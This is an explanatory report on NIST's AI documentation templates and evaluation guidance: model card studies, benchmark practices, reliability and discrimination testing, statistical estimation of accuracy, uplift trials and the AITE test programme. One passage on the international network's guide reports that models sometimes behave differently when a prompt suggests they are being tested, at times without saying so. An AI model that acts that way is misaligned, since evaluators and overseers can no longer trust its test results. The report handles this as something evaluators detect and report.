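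For the 21 most popular models, Bajcsy and Keyrouz interpret the correlation of −0.04 as a sign that all the developers had invested adequately in documentation. But a correlation near zero does not mean that the cards are equally good. They note that three of the models have cards with minimal headings, and suggest that these models spread by word of mouth.

#### Other explanations for the correlation

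Even a strong correlation would not show that better cards cause more downloads. Longer cards share more words with any template, and popular models tend to have longer cards. A large company can afford to build a better model and hire a better writer for its card. Developers may also improve a card after a model becomes popular because users keep asking questions.

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of reuse. Bajcsy and Keyrouz note that some researchers may use Hugging Face to store successive versions of their own work, which would distort the counts. A hospital that downloads a model and then deletes it as unsuitable still adds one to the count. If the card had listed the model's limits, the hospital might not have downloaded it, so honest documentation could lower the count.

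*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) has the same difficulty establishing causes. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to predict a dataset's download ranking from the text of its card. They then took 567 cards with a section on how to use the dataset, deleted that section and asked for new predictions. The predicted downloads fell. This shows that the model had learned to associate such sections with popular datasets, but not what would happen if a real dataset lost its section. The researchers suggest studying what happens when creators add one.

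Liang and colleagues changed real cards in their experiment, with mixed results. Their new cards averaged 597 words, so the experiment tested whether a full card is better than almost none. It did not compare templates. They recommend larger randomised studies that also look at how people use the models.

### Common practice as a guide for NIST

If the errors were fixed and the blank forms filtered out, Bajcsy and Keyrouz would have a good picture of what developers write. They call this "best practices", but they define the term as practices common in the community. They propose updating NIST's templates based on the cards of the most downloaded or most liked models.

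Common practice is a poor guide to what a template should ask for, because a template is meant to elicit facts that developers tend to leave out. In 2022, fewer than a fifth of cards had a section on limitations. If NIST followed common practice, it would have a reason to drop the limitations field, and the lack of such sections in later cards would then seem to justify the decision. Popularity is not a much better guide, because the most downloaded models are often small components that engineers already know well. A hospital buying a clinical product needs different information from an engineer using one of those components.

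To guard against this, Bajcsy and Keyrouz want people to review the suggestions, and they say that any revision must go through technical and governance review. With that restriction, their software could be useful for noticing new subjects. If thousands of developers began to add a heading on how a model uses external tools, NIST or SC 42 could find out within weeks and consider a new field. Counting the words in every card took about 32 hours on a laptop, so the monitoring needs little computing power.

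The comparison could also show which parts of a template are unfamiliar to developers. If they rarely write about a subject, the template's field for it probably needs a better explanation or an example, but it may still be the most valuable field in the template.

### How to find out whether a template works

Validating NIST's template means checking that developers can complete it with reasonable effort, that they interpret its fields in the same way, and that readers make better decisions using the completed template. Resemblance to existing model cards is at best indirect evidence on the first point.

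#### Pilots

In a pilot, developers use the template on real datasets or models and report what happened. In the July draft, Amironesei and Dunietz welcome pilots of the base templates, the default profiles and any other profile, and say that the lessons will probably remain useful after the text goes to a standards organisation. But the steps that NIST lists for writing a zero draft consist of proposals and rounds of comments, and none requires anyone to try the template, so NIST depends on volunteers to run pilots.

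It would help if NIST told volunteers what to record. Halden could note how many hours each field took, which fields it left empty and why, and which questions its staff could not answer without a new test. The same records from ten companies would give NIST much better evidence than ten letters calling the template helpful or burdensome. Gebru and colleagues learned from such a trial that product teams avoided the section on ethics, which few people would have mentioned in a comment.

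Pilots should include different kinds of authors. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* says that a full card needs input from three roles: a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", someone who can analyse how technology and society affect each other, such as a lawyer or an ethicist. One person may fill several roles. Hugging Face's *User Studies* adds that if product managers write the card, the people who built the model become detached from its readers, while engineers may stress only some of what readers need. A template that works for a company with staff in all three roles could still fail for Halden or for a hobbyist.

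Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, since a company that offers to test a documentation template presumably already cares about documentation. NIST could partly correct for this by also recruiting developers whose model cards are nearly empty and paying them for their time.

#### Agreement between people who fill it in

A shared template makes documents comparable only if different people put the same fact in the same place. Amironesei and Dunietz ask reviewers how to describe the fields so that people can fill them in "reliably and consistently", and whether the fields are distinct enough from one another. An experiment could answer both questions better than reviewers' opinions.

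Suppose that two people receive the same 100 facts about Halden's model and decide separately whether each one belongs under evaluation. They both say yes to 20 facts and no to 60. They disagree about the other 20, with each of them saying yes to 10. They agree on 80% of the facts, which sounds good. But each said yes to 30%, so they would agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

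kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

They reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A program that looked for test results under the evaluation heading would miss some of them, even though both documents used NIST's headings.

The same experiment could settle how the template should explain each field, which NIST has left open. The July draft uses definitions, such as "Information describing the methods used to obtain the data". NIST is also considering completed examples and instructions about what a field shall, should or may include. NIST could give each version to a different group and keep the one that produces the most agreement. This would take a few dozen people perhaps a day.

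High agreement would not make a field useful. Everyone can agree on where to put the release date.

#### Trials with readers

The most direct test is whether readers choose better. Researchers could give hospital staff documents about several models, one of which is clearly the most suitable for a described task, and ask them to choose. They would assign the readers at random to one of three groups:

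- The first group reads documents that developers wrote in their own formats.
- The second reads the same facts rearranged under NIST's headings.
- The third reads what the developers write when they follow NIST's default profile.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the benefit of a common format, while comparing the last two would mostly measure whether the profile leads developers to disclose more. The base template requires almost no disclosure, so its benefit would appear mainly in the first comparison.

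If 60% of readers choose the best model without the template, a trial with about 150 readers in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with it. Detecting a smaller benefit would take more readers, but even a saving of ten minutes per comparison might justify a template that many buyers use. The researchers should therefore record time as well as accuracy. They should also ask how confident readers are, because a neat official format could make people more confident in a bad choice.

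Some readers in the trial should have an AI assistant, since many buyers will use one. An assistant may find a licence or a test score under any heading, in which case a common format would save less time than NIST expects. If the trial showed this, NIST would have reason to put less effort into arranging fields and more into deciding which facts to require.

Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to test their documents with readers where their objectives call for it. This advice applies at least as strongly to NIST's template, because every document that follows the template would repeat any confusing field in it.

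#### Running the model from its card

Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest another test, which they call a "real test" of documentation quality. Somebody would follow a card's instructions to install the software, download the test data and run the model, then compare the outputs with what the card leads them to expect. They propose giving this work to an AI agent on secured hardware, which would make it possible to check many cards.

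This check is much better than counting words, because a blank form would fail immediately. It could also expose invented or outdated results when the card includes the test data. But it works only for models that outsiders can run, and it covers only part of what buyers need. An agent could confirm that Halden's model runs, but it would pass a card that never mentioned the risk of using the model for discharge instructions.

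## Guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests

NIST's model template has a field for test results, but two developers can report scores from the same benchmark that aren't comparable. For example, one may have allowed ten attempts at each question and the other only one. NIST covers how to run such tests in a separate document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released as a draft on January 30, 2026. It deals with automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers instead of people.

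NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems. Its practices are voluntary and preliminary, and draw on CAISI's experience of evaluating leading models with American AI companies.

### The nine practices

Suppose a hospital is choosing a model to summarise doctors' notes and finds a benchmark of 100 questions about invented patient records. A typical question asks which drug the doctor stopped in March. Each question has one correct answer, so software can grade the model's answers. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST considers automated benchmarks most useful for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well for subjective tasks, or when people work alongside the model. The hospital can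 therefore use the benchmark to check whether a model finds the right drug, but not whether doctors like its summaries.

#### Choosing what to measure

The first practice is to define the objective. Evaluators should record how they will use the results and which capability they want to measure. The hospital could write that it will use the scores to choose between two models and wants to know how accurately each reports medication changes. It should also decide whether typical or worst-case performance matters more. NIST treats measuring worst-case performance as an emerging practice, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

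The second practice is to select benchmarks that fit the objective. Evaluators should document what each benchmark measures and whether it measures the capability directly or by proxy. The 100 questions are a proxy, because a model that names the right drug when asked could still leave it out of a summary. NIST has elsewhere given the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" that rest on a model's accuracy at answering maths problems. Evaluators should also consider contamination, the overlap between training and test data that CDT wanted developers to disclose.

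#### Running the test

The third practice is to design the protocol, which covers every choice about how to put the questions to the model and grade its answers. NIST names four considerations, and they can conflict. For comparability, the hospital would give both models the same instructions, but to get the best performance from each, it might have to word the instructions differently. External validity means results should hold in real use, so the records should contain the abbreviations the hospital's doctors use. Cost control favours fewer attempts and less computing power for each answer.

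Smith reports that NIST singles out internet access as an especially important choice, because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Agents, models that use tools for multi-step tasks, need further settings. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) mentions some that NIST covers: the software that connects the model to its tools, limits on time and cost, and rules for when to stop.

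NIST then advises on writing the code that runs the test. *Best Practice*, a later guide by government evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and recommends numbering every version of the code. If the hospital corrects a fault in the grading, anyone can tell which scores came before the correction.

Evaluators should also record their results, prompt and settings each time they run the test. Suppose a developer updates its model and the model's score on a hospital's test falls from 74% to 70%. With these records, the hospital can check whether a change in the instructions, rather than the update, might explain the drop.

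The sixth practice is debugging, which means looking for faults in the test itself. For example, a model may answer "paracetamol" when the answer key contains only "acetaminophen", the American name for the same drug. The software then marks a correct answer wrong, which understates the model's accuracy.

#### Reporting the results

The last three practices concern what evaluators do with the scores. Evaluators should analyse the scores statistically and report the uncertainty, for instance with a standard error or a confidence interval. NIST names two sources of random variation: a model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have produced a different score. Prompt format can also shift the score, and a standard analysis may not account for that.

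Evaluators should share the details of the test and its data, and qualify their claims. For example, if a model correctly answers 70% of 100 questions about invented records, a hospital can report that result but should not report that the model is 70% accurate on medical notes.

### What evaluators should disclose

Across these practices, NIST asks evaluators to document or publish the following:

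- how they intend to use the results, and which capability they want to measure
- what each benchmark measures, and whether it does so directly or by proxy
- the settings of the protocol, such as the prompt and the number of attempts
- the uncertainty of each score
- overall scores and, where appropriate, the results for each question
- transcripts, which are full records of what the model received and produced
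- the limits of any claim based on the results

NIST only weakly recommends reporting two of the most useful items. It says evaluators should "consider" reporting results for each question, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With the results for each question, an outsider could recalculate the uncertainty or notice that most of the errors involve one type of drug. One reason for caution is that publishing a benchmark's questions and answers makes it more likely that future models will train on them.

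Researchers have also proposed forms for reporting evaluations. *EvalCards* (2025) examines several recent model releases and reports that developers often give a benchmark's name and a score without specifying what the benchmark is intended to measure. NIST's second practice addresses this omission. Eval Factsheets, a questionnaire that Bordes and colleagues proposed in December 2025, has five parts, which cover who made an evaluation and when, what it evaluates, what it consists of, how it works, and how far people can rely on it. Some answers are mandatory and others are recommended.

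A factsheet describes the evaluation itself, so a benchmark's creators can write one for everyone who uses it. Much of NIST's list covers a single run of the benchmark by one evaluator. The hospital would need both kinds of information, since a good benchmark can produce a misleading score if it is run with internet access. Two more forms add to the surplus of templates that Mamirov and colleagues describe, unless developers can paste the answers into the evaluation field of a model card.

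### Whether a model succeeds every time

Two different models can each score 70% on a 100-question test. The first always answers the same 70 questions correctly and fails the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of success on every question. If the hospital asks each question five times, the first model gets 70 questions right on all five attempts, while the second gets about 17 (100 × 0.7⁵). The hospital may be able to work around the first model's failures, for instance if they all involve one kind of record, but it can't predict when the second model will fail.

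The researchers at Princeton University want NIST to treat this kind of reliability as a separate objective. They divide it into four parts: consistency across repeated attempts, robustness to changed conditions, the model's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined score for the first three parts of reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a tool that failed to respond, but failed when the researchers reworded the same request.

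The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. Newer models may also be more reliable. The comment describes reliability as independent of capability. That is an overstatement, because a model that succeeds 99% of the time can't be very inconsistent. But the distinction matters for models with middling scores, and for tasks where even a rare failure is very serious.

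The researchers mainly want evaluators to run repeated attempts. NIST lists the number of attempts as one of many settings to be weighed against cost, while the researchers think it should be a basic part of the protocol. They also want evaluators to reword prompts, simulate tool faults and ask models how confident they are. With five attempts at each of five wordings, a test costs 25 times as much as a single run. That is affordable for 100 short questions but perhaps not for agents that work for hours on each task. NIST could reasonably recommend this extra testing for systems that will act without a person checking their work. The researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but not for replacing one.

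Their work also supports two of NIST's existing practices. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, they used transcripts to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which the final scores would not have revealed. The benchmark's answer key also contained errors, so a model that confidently gave a correct answer looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. After the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

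### What benchmarks leave out

A carefully run test can still measure the wrong thing. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), 18 civil rights and civil society groups, including CDT, argued that NIST gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. The Alliance had applied the draft by testing whether several language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure.

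The groups distinguish two kinds of discrimination, neither of which an accuracy benchmark would detect. Disparate treatment means different outputs for the same input, depending on a person's group. An evaluator could test for it by describing two buyers with identical incomes and preferences but different races, then comparing the recommendations. Disparate impact means unequal outcomes even when the model treats everyone by the same rule. A model that steers all buyers with small savings away from areas with good schools could have this effect if savings differ between groups.

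The housing test also exposed practical problems. People who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The Alliance used another language model as a judge and warned that the whole test could break if its provider withdrew that model. The letter doesn't report how often the tested models steered buyers, so it is better evidence of how hard such tests are to run than of how biased the models are.

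The groups asked for stricter guidance in areas such as housing, lending, employment and healthcare, including results for each protected group, human review and monitoring after release. They also wanted evaluators to involve legal and compliance staff, and NIST to recommend what to do when a test reveals harm. In several requests, they asked NIST to "require" something, which would have little force in voluntary guidance. A smaller request would be easy to adopt. Evaluators would document whether their chosen benchmark can detect unequal results between groups, which the hospital could do in a sentence.

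They also asked NIST and CAISI to put resources into public benchmarks for these areas. A good benchmark of patient records, like a shared template, would be expensive for one hospital to write but useful to all of them. The benchmark, however, can become a less reliable test as developers train on it.

### What happened to the draft

The comment period ended on March 31, 2026. NIST had said that it did not plan to publish the feedback, and it does not seem to have replied publicly to either letter. It also does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The international network's July guide still linked to the January draft.

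In the meantime, NIST (2026) published a report, AI 800-4, on the gaps and open questions in monitoring AI systems after release, which is one of the subjects the civil rights groups raised. The report came out in March and drew on workshops from 2025, so it was not a reply to them. NIST had also said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On November 24 it released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22. "Uplift" means how much a model improves what people can do compared with, say, an internet search.

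### The international version

The international network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. CAISI hosted a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where members and people from industry discussed automated evaluations. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including the draft of AI 800-2. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice guide in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

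| | NIST AI 800-2 | The network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, users and independent evaluators | Independent evaluators |
| AI agents | Covers them | Mostly refers readers to other documents |
| Getting a model's best performance | One consideration in designing the protocol | A section of its own, with a suggested way to divide the questions |
| Analysis and reporting | Three practices | Leaves out the interpretation of results, but asks for uncertainty estimates |

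The guide's most specific addition is its advice on adjusting prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If the hospital tries 20 prompts on all 100 questions and reports the best score, that score will be too high, because part of the prompt's success was luck on those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for examining closely how the model behaves, 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompt, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score.

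The network also gives advice on faults that an average score can hide. When one language model grades another, people should check a sample of the grades. A company that hosts a model may run a compressed version that performs worse, so evaluators should compare their early results with published scores. Models sometimes behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that they are being tested. If a transcript shows that a model recognised a test, evaluators should report it, although a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

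All this is a lot of work for a small evaluator. The network acknowledges that it is still an open question which steps people with few resources should prioritize. A hospital with one analyst might find an answer more useful than another recommended practice.

### Accuracy on these questions and on questions of this kind

The hospital wants to know how its model will handle new questions about its own patients that are similar to those 100. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that could have been in the set. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is much less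 certain.

#### A worked example

Suppose the hospital asks each of the 100 questions ten times and the model gets 700 of the 1,000 answers right. The success rate varies by question, with a standard deviation of 0.4 around the average of 0.7. That is a wide spread, so the model gets most questions right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

The first source of error is chance variation in the model's answers to the same question. If the model has a success rate of *p* on a question, a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over all the questions, this is the mean of *p* minus the mean of *p*², or 0.7 − (0.7² + 0.4²) = 0.05. The second source is the choice of questions, which has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16 per question and matters only if the hospital wants to draw conclusions about other questions.

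| What the hospital estimates | Calculation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 questions | √(0.05 ÷ 1,000) | 0.7 points | 68.6% to 71.4% |
| Accuracy on questions of this kind | √(0.16 ÷ 100 + 0.05 ÷ 1,000) | 4.1 points | 62.0% to 78.0% |
| Either one, wrongly treating all 1,000 answers as independent | √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) | 1.4 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |

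The shortcut calculation in the last row is wrong for both purposes. It overstates the uncertainty about these 100 questions twofold and understates the uncertainty about similar questions almost threefold.

More attempts at the same questions would hardly improve the wider estimate. Its standard error is 4.6 points with one attempt at each question, 4.1 with ten, and would still be 4.0 with an unlimited number. If the hospital instead asked 1,000 different questions once each, it would collect as many answers as with ten attempts and the standard error would be 1.4 points, but somebody would have to write 900 more questions. The repeated attempts that the Princeton researchers want are still worthwhile because they show whether a model is consistent.

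By the same arithmetic, dividing the questions as the network suggests makes the final score less precise. If the hospital keeps only 25 questions for the final score, the standard error for questions of this kind rises to 8.1 points, and the confidence interval extends about 16 points on either side of the score. The network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A hospital with only 100 questions might do better to use a few to adjust the prompt and keep most for the final test.

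The distinction can also change which model the hospital prefers. Suppose a second model scores 75% on the same questions, with as much luck within each question as the first. On these 100 questions, the second model's 5-point lead has a standard error of 1.0 point, so it is clearly better. But the lead also varies between questions. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error for similar questions in general is √(0.09 ÷ 100 + 0.10 ÷ 1,000), or 3.2 points. The 95% interval then runs from about −1 to 11 points, and the first model might be just as good on the hospital's own records. Keller and colleagues' data contained real cases in which two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general.

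#### The mixed model

The calculations above need only averages and variances. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version for benchmarks is:

log(*p*ₘᵢ ÷ (1 − *p*ₘᵢ)) = *a*ₘ − *d*ᵢ, with *d*ᵢ ~ Normal(0, *σ*²)

Here *p*ₘᵢ is the chance that AI model *m* answers question *i* correctly on one attempt. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *a*ₘ is the model's ability and *d*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. Difficulties follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of *σ*. The more a model's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

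The generalized linear mixed model is "linear" because it subtracts a question's difficulty from an AI model's ability, and "generalized" because the result determines the odds of success rather than the score directly. It is "mixed" because it treats each AI model's ability as a fixed number and each question's difficulty as a random draw.

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. The chance falls to 27% on a hard question with a difficulty of 2 and rises to 95% on an easy one with a difficulty of −2. These three chances average 65%, so the evaluator can't use the chance for an average question as the estimate of generalized accuracy and has to average the chances over the whole bell curve.

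#### The test on 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They compared the mixed model with simpler averages and ran the methods on simulated data.

On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy but different confidence intervals. According to NIST's *New Report*, a simple average with no repeated attempts gave the widest intervals, an average over several attempts gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. Narrow intervals are only an advantage if they contain the true value as often as they should. The simulations are better evidence of this, because researchers know the true value in a simulation but not on a real benchmark. NIST says the method works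 when the model is "well specified", meaning its assumptions fit the data.

The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 language models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may be because humans and language models struggle with different things, or because the labels are inaccurate even for humans.

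Two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard show why an average score is not enough. The models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The penguin questions varied more in difficulty, but a model was more likely to change its answer between attempts at the same fallacy question. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to add a similar breakdown to AI 800-2, about six weeks after NIST had published a method for it.

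#### What the model needs

NIST argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use and disclose its assumptions. The simple version above needs several:

- The questions must resemble a random sample of the wider kind. If they all come from a heart clinic, the result may not hold for children's medicine, and a larger sample from the same clinic won't fix that.
- The model must not have seen the questions in training.
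- Difficulties must roughly follow a bell curve. They would not if half the questions were trivial and the other half nearly impossible.
- All the AI models must find the same questions hard. If one struggles with abbreviations and another with long records, the evaluator needs a more complex formula.
- Repeated attempts must be independent. An online service that stores an answer and returns it again would break this assumption.
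- Questions must be unrelated except for what the formula captures. Several questions about the same patient record could all be hard for the same reason.

The simpler calculations don't assume a bell curve or shared difficulties, but they still need most of the other assumptions. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If the hospital's 100 questions came from only 20 records, with five questions about each, and the model's success depended entirely on the record, the standard error for similar questions would be 9.0 points instead of 4.1. Evaluators can partly check for this by looking for errors that cluster in particular records, and they can allow for it by adding a term for each record to the formula. They can also check the results for the bell curve. They can't tell from the scores alone whether the questions resemble those the hospital's doctors will ask, so somebody who knows the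 hospital's records has to read the questions.

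## Three ways to guide testing: a general framework, a method guide and a ready-made test

NIST's benchmark guidance is for people who have already decided to use a benchmark. Three other NIST efforts address other testing needs, and each leaves the user less to decide than the one before. An outline for a general testing standard lets each organisation choose its own methods. A draft guide covers one kind of evaluation, which measures how much AI improves what people can do. The AI Technology Evaluation programme (AITE) supplies the questions and the scoring, so a developer only has to submit a model.

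### A framework without methods

NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the other topic in the Zero Drafts pilot. People often use these four words loosely, and NIST wants to give each a fixed meaning so that a developer who calls a system "verified" and a buyer who reads the claim understand it the same way. The examples below are invented and again concern a hospital that wants AI to summarise doctors' notes.

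| Term | Meaning in the outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any documented judgement of how far something meets set criteria | Comparing three vendors' products |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specifications | Checking that summaries stay under 200 words, as the contract demands |
| Validation | Evaluation against the needs of a particular use | Finding out whether the summaries help this hospital's doctors |
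| Testing | One method of evaluation, which measures defined characteristics by a repeatable procedure | Counting the drug changes that the summaries leave out in 200 records |

A product can pass verification but fail validation, for instance if 200 words are too few for complicated patients. The vendor can do verification alone, but validation requires knowledge of the hospital. Interviews with doctors can be part of an evaluation, but they aren't a test in NIST's sense.

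An organisation is meant to start from its objectives, turn them into requirements, and only then choose evaluation activities that could show whether the system meets them. Suppose the hospital wants its doctors to read less without missing anything important. One requirement might be that a summary mentions every change of medication. The hospital can test for that by counting omissions, once it has defined a change. But "anything important" also includes facts that nobody thought to list, so the hospital might also ask doctors to compare some summaries with the full notes. NIST warns that broad judgements like these tend to be less precise and more expensive than a count. A count is more consistent but reveals less about the system.

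A mistake early in this process can make the later work useless. NIST's example is an organisation that wants a secure system but defines security as the security of the model alone. Even good tests will then miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. NIST also notes that a model's developer knows little about how customers will use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. This reasoning is close to CDT's argument that documentation should cover whole systems. NIST published the outline a year before it again limited its documentation templates to datasets and models.

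NIST avoids prescribing methods because they are changing too quickly to standardise and the right choice depends on the system, its use and the evaluation's purpose. It plans to describe common methods in an appendix, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Even a good method may give only a probable answer. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is generally not feasible for large models, according to the outline. Results can also go out of date when the system or its surroundings change.

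These are good reasons, but the framework will do little to make results comparable. Two hospitals could follow it carefully, one counting missed drug changes and the other surveying doctors, and nobody could tell which had the better product. NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are and why they made their main choices. Those details will help someone studying one report closely more than someone comparing twenty.

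An organisation that sets its own objectives can set easy ones. The outline partly guards against this by calling for input from interested parties and for independent assessors. The force of these safeguards will depend on whether the final text requires or only recommends them.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, welcomed the project in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). But on July 30, 2026, a year after the outline appeared, NIST still listed the standard as an outline. The delay probably matters less than it would for a guide to specific methods, since definitions and general processes go out of date slowly. Still, organisations now choosing tests have only a plan for the framework.

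### Measuring what people can do with AI

NIST's draft guide on uplift, SP 2400-801, covers a single kind of evaluation, so it can be much more specific than a framework for all evaluations.

A benchmark can't measure uplift directly because no people take part. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines human uplift studies, which it describes as measuring AI's effect on human performance through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the AI. The groups should then be alike on average in skill and experience, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

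Suppose a hospital gives 200 doctors a difficult patient record that contains a dangerous combination of drugs. Half may use a search engine, and the other half may use the same search engine and an AI assistant. In the first group, 55 doctors find the problem, and in the second, 70 do. The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28. Halving that interval would take about 800 doctors, which is one reason such studies cost far more than benchmarks.

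The assistant might find the dangerous combination in 90% of records when it works alone. Nobody could work out the 15 points from that score, because some doctors will ask the wrong question and others will get the right answer and not believe it.

#### The comparison group

The size of the uplift also depends on what the other group may use. Suppose the hospital had tried three comparison groups:

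| What the comparison group may use | Doctors who find the problem | Uplift from the new assistant, which reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 30 points |
| A search engine | 55% | 15 points |
| A search engine and last year's assistant | 66% | 4 points |

A vendor would presumably prefer to advertise the 30 points. The hospital should care more about the 15 if its doctors already have a search engine, or the 4 if they already use last year's assistant.

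Choosing a comparison is harder when evaluators worry that a model could help people do harm. Comparing it with the tools already available shows what a new release would add. But if evaluators compare each model only with the one before, five releases that each add four points would together add 20 points without any single study showing a large effect. Evaluators could avoid this by also keeping a fixed comparison, such as a search engine without AI, though it gets harder over time to find participants who are used to working that way.

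#### Other choices in the design

Researchers can ask each person to do one task with the AI and another without it, instead of splitting people into groups. This usually takes fewer people, because researchers can compare each person's two results. But someone who learns a method from the AI in the first task may use that method in the second task, without the AI, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Varying the order of the tasks only partly solves this.

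Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work on uplift studies and found methodological difficulties at every stage. The remedies they document include standard task libraries and infrastructure that tracks versions. Versions matter because a company may update its assistant partway through a study, so early and late participants in effect use different products. With a shared library, each research team would not have to invent its own tasks, and studies would be easier to compare.

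To interpret an uplift figure, a reader needs to know at least who took part, what the comparison group could use, which version of the model the other group had and how much practice that group got. A small effect among experienced doctors doesn't rule out a large one among students. If the study tests a dangerous ability, the researchers also have to give outsiders enough information to judge the method without publishing the task itself.

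### Tests that NIST runs itself

AITE takes most of these decisions away from the user. NIST (2026) launched it in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model. NIST runs each model on data that the model's developer has not seen, so every model gets the same questions under the same rules.

Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules can apply as a model provider or a data provider. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can get, and learns how well leading models perform on it. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easily it can turn them into tests. It will take models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually.

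The results are public and, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*, will name the organisation behind each model, so a developer can't submit a model and then hide a bad score.

All three initial tests use images, and in all of them a lower score is better.

| Test | Material | The model's task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images of measurements from tiny devices that trap electrons | Give the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | Mean squared error |
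| Human genome | 10,000 images of DNA data, each with a list of supposed genetic variants | Decide whether the whole list is correct | Average of two error rates |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decide whether the frames show a public safety event | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms |

NIST's own pages describe AITE in terms of performance, and none of the three tests checks whether a model behaves harmfully. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), however, describes AITE as focused on safety analysis.

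#### What the first scores mean

NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives example scores for an unnamed open model from autumn 2025, which scored 0.27 on quantum dots. According to NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026), the score for each image is the average squared difference between the model's three probabilities and the correct ones, so lower is better. If the correct answer is certainly "one dot", guessing with a probability of one third for each answer scores (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3 = 0.22, which is better than the example model's score.

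A model that scores 0.27 may still have learned something about quantum dots. A model that always puts 100% on one answer scores 0 when it is right and 0.67 when it is wrong, so it would get 0.27 overall if it were right about 60% of the time. The measure penalizes overconfidence, which is useful if a laboratory wants to know when to trust the model, but a reader who sees only "0.27" will probably not realize that.

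The example model scored 0.56 on the genome test, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57, while tossing a coin would score 0.50 on average. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) explains that the test concentrates on difficult regions of the genome because most of the sequence contains no variants. The result shows that the test is hard for one older model, but current models may do much better.

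The public safety score is more complicated. In NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), NIST assumes that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed event and that events occur 1% of the time. The final formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

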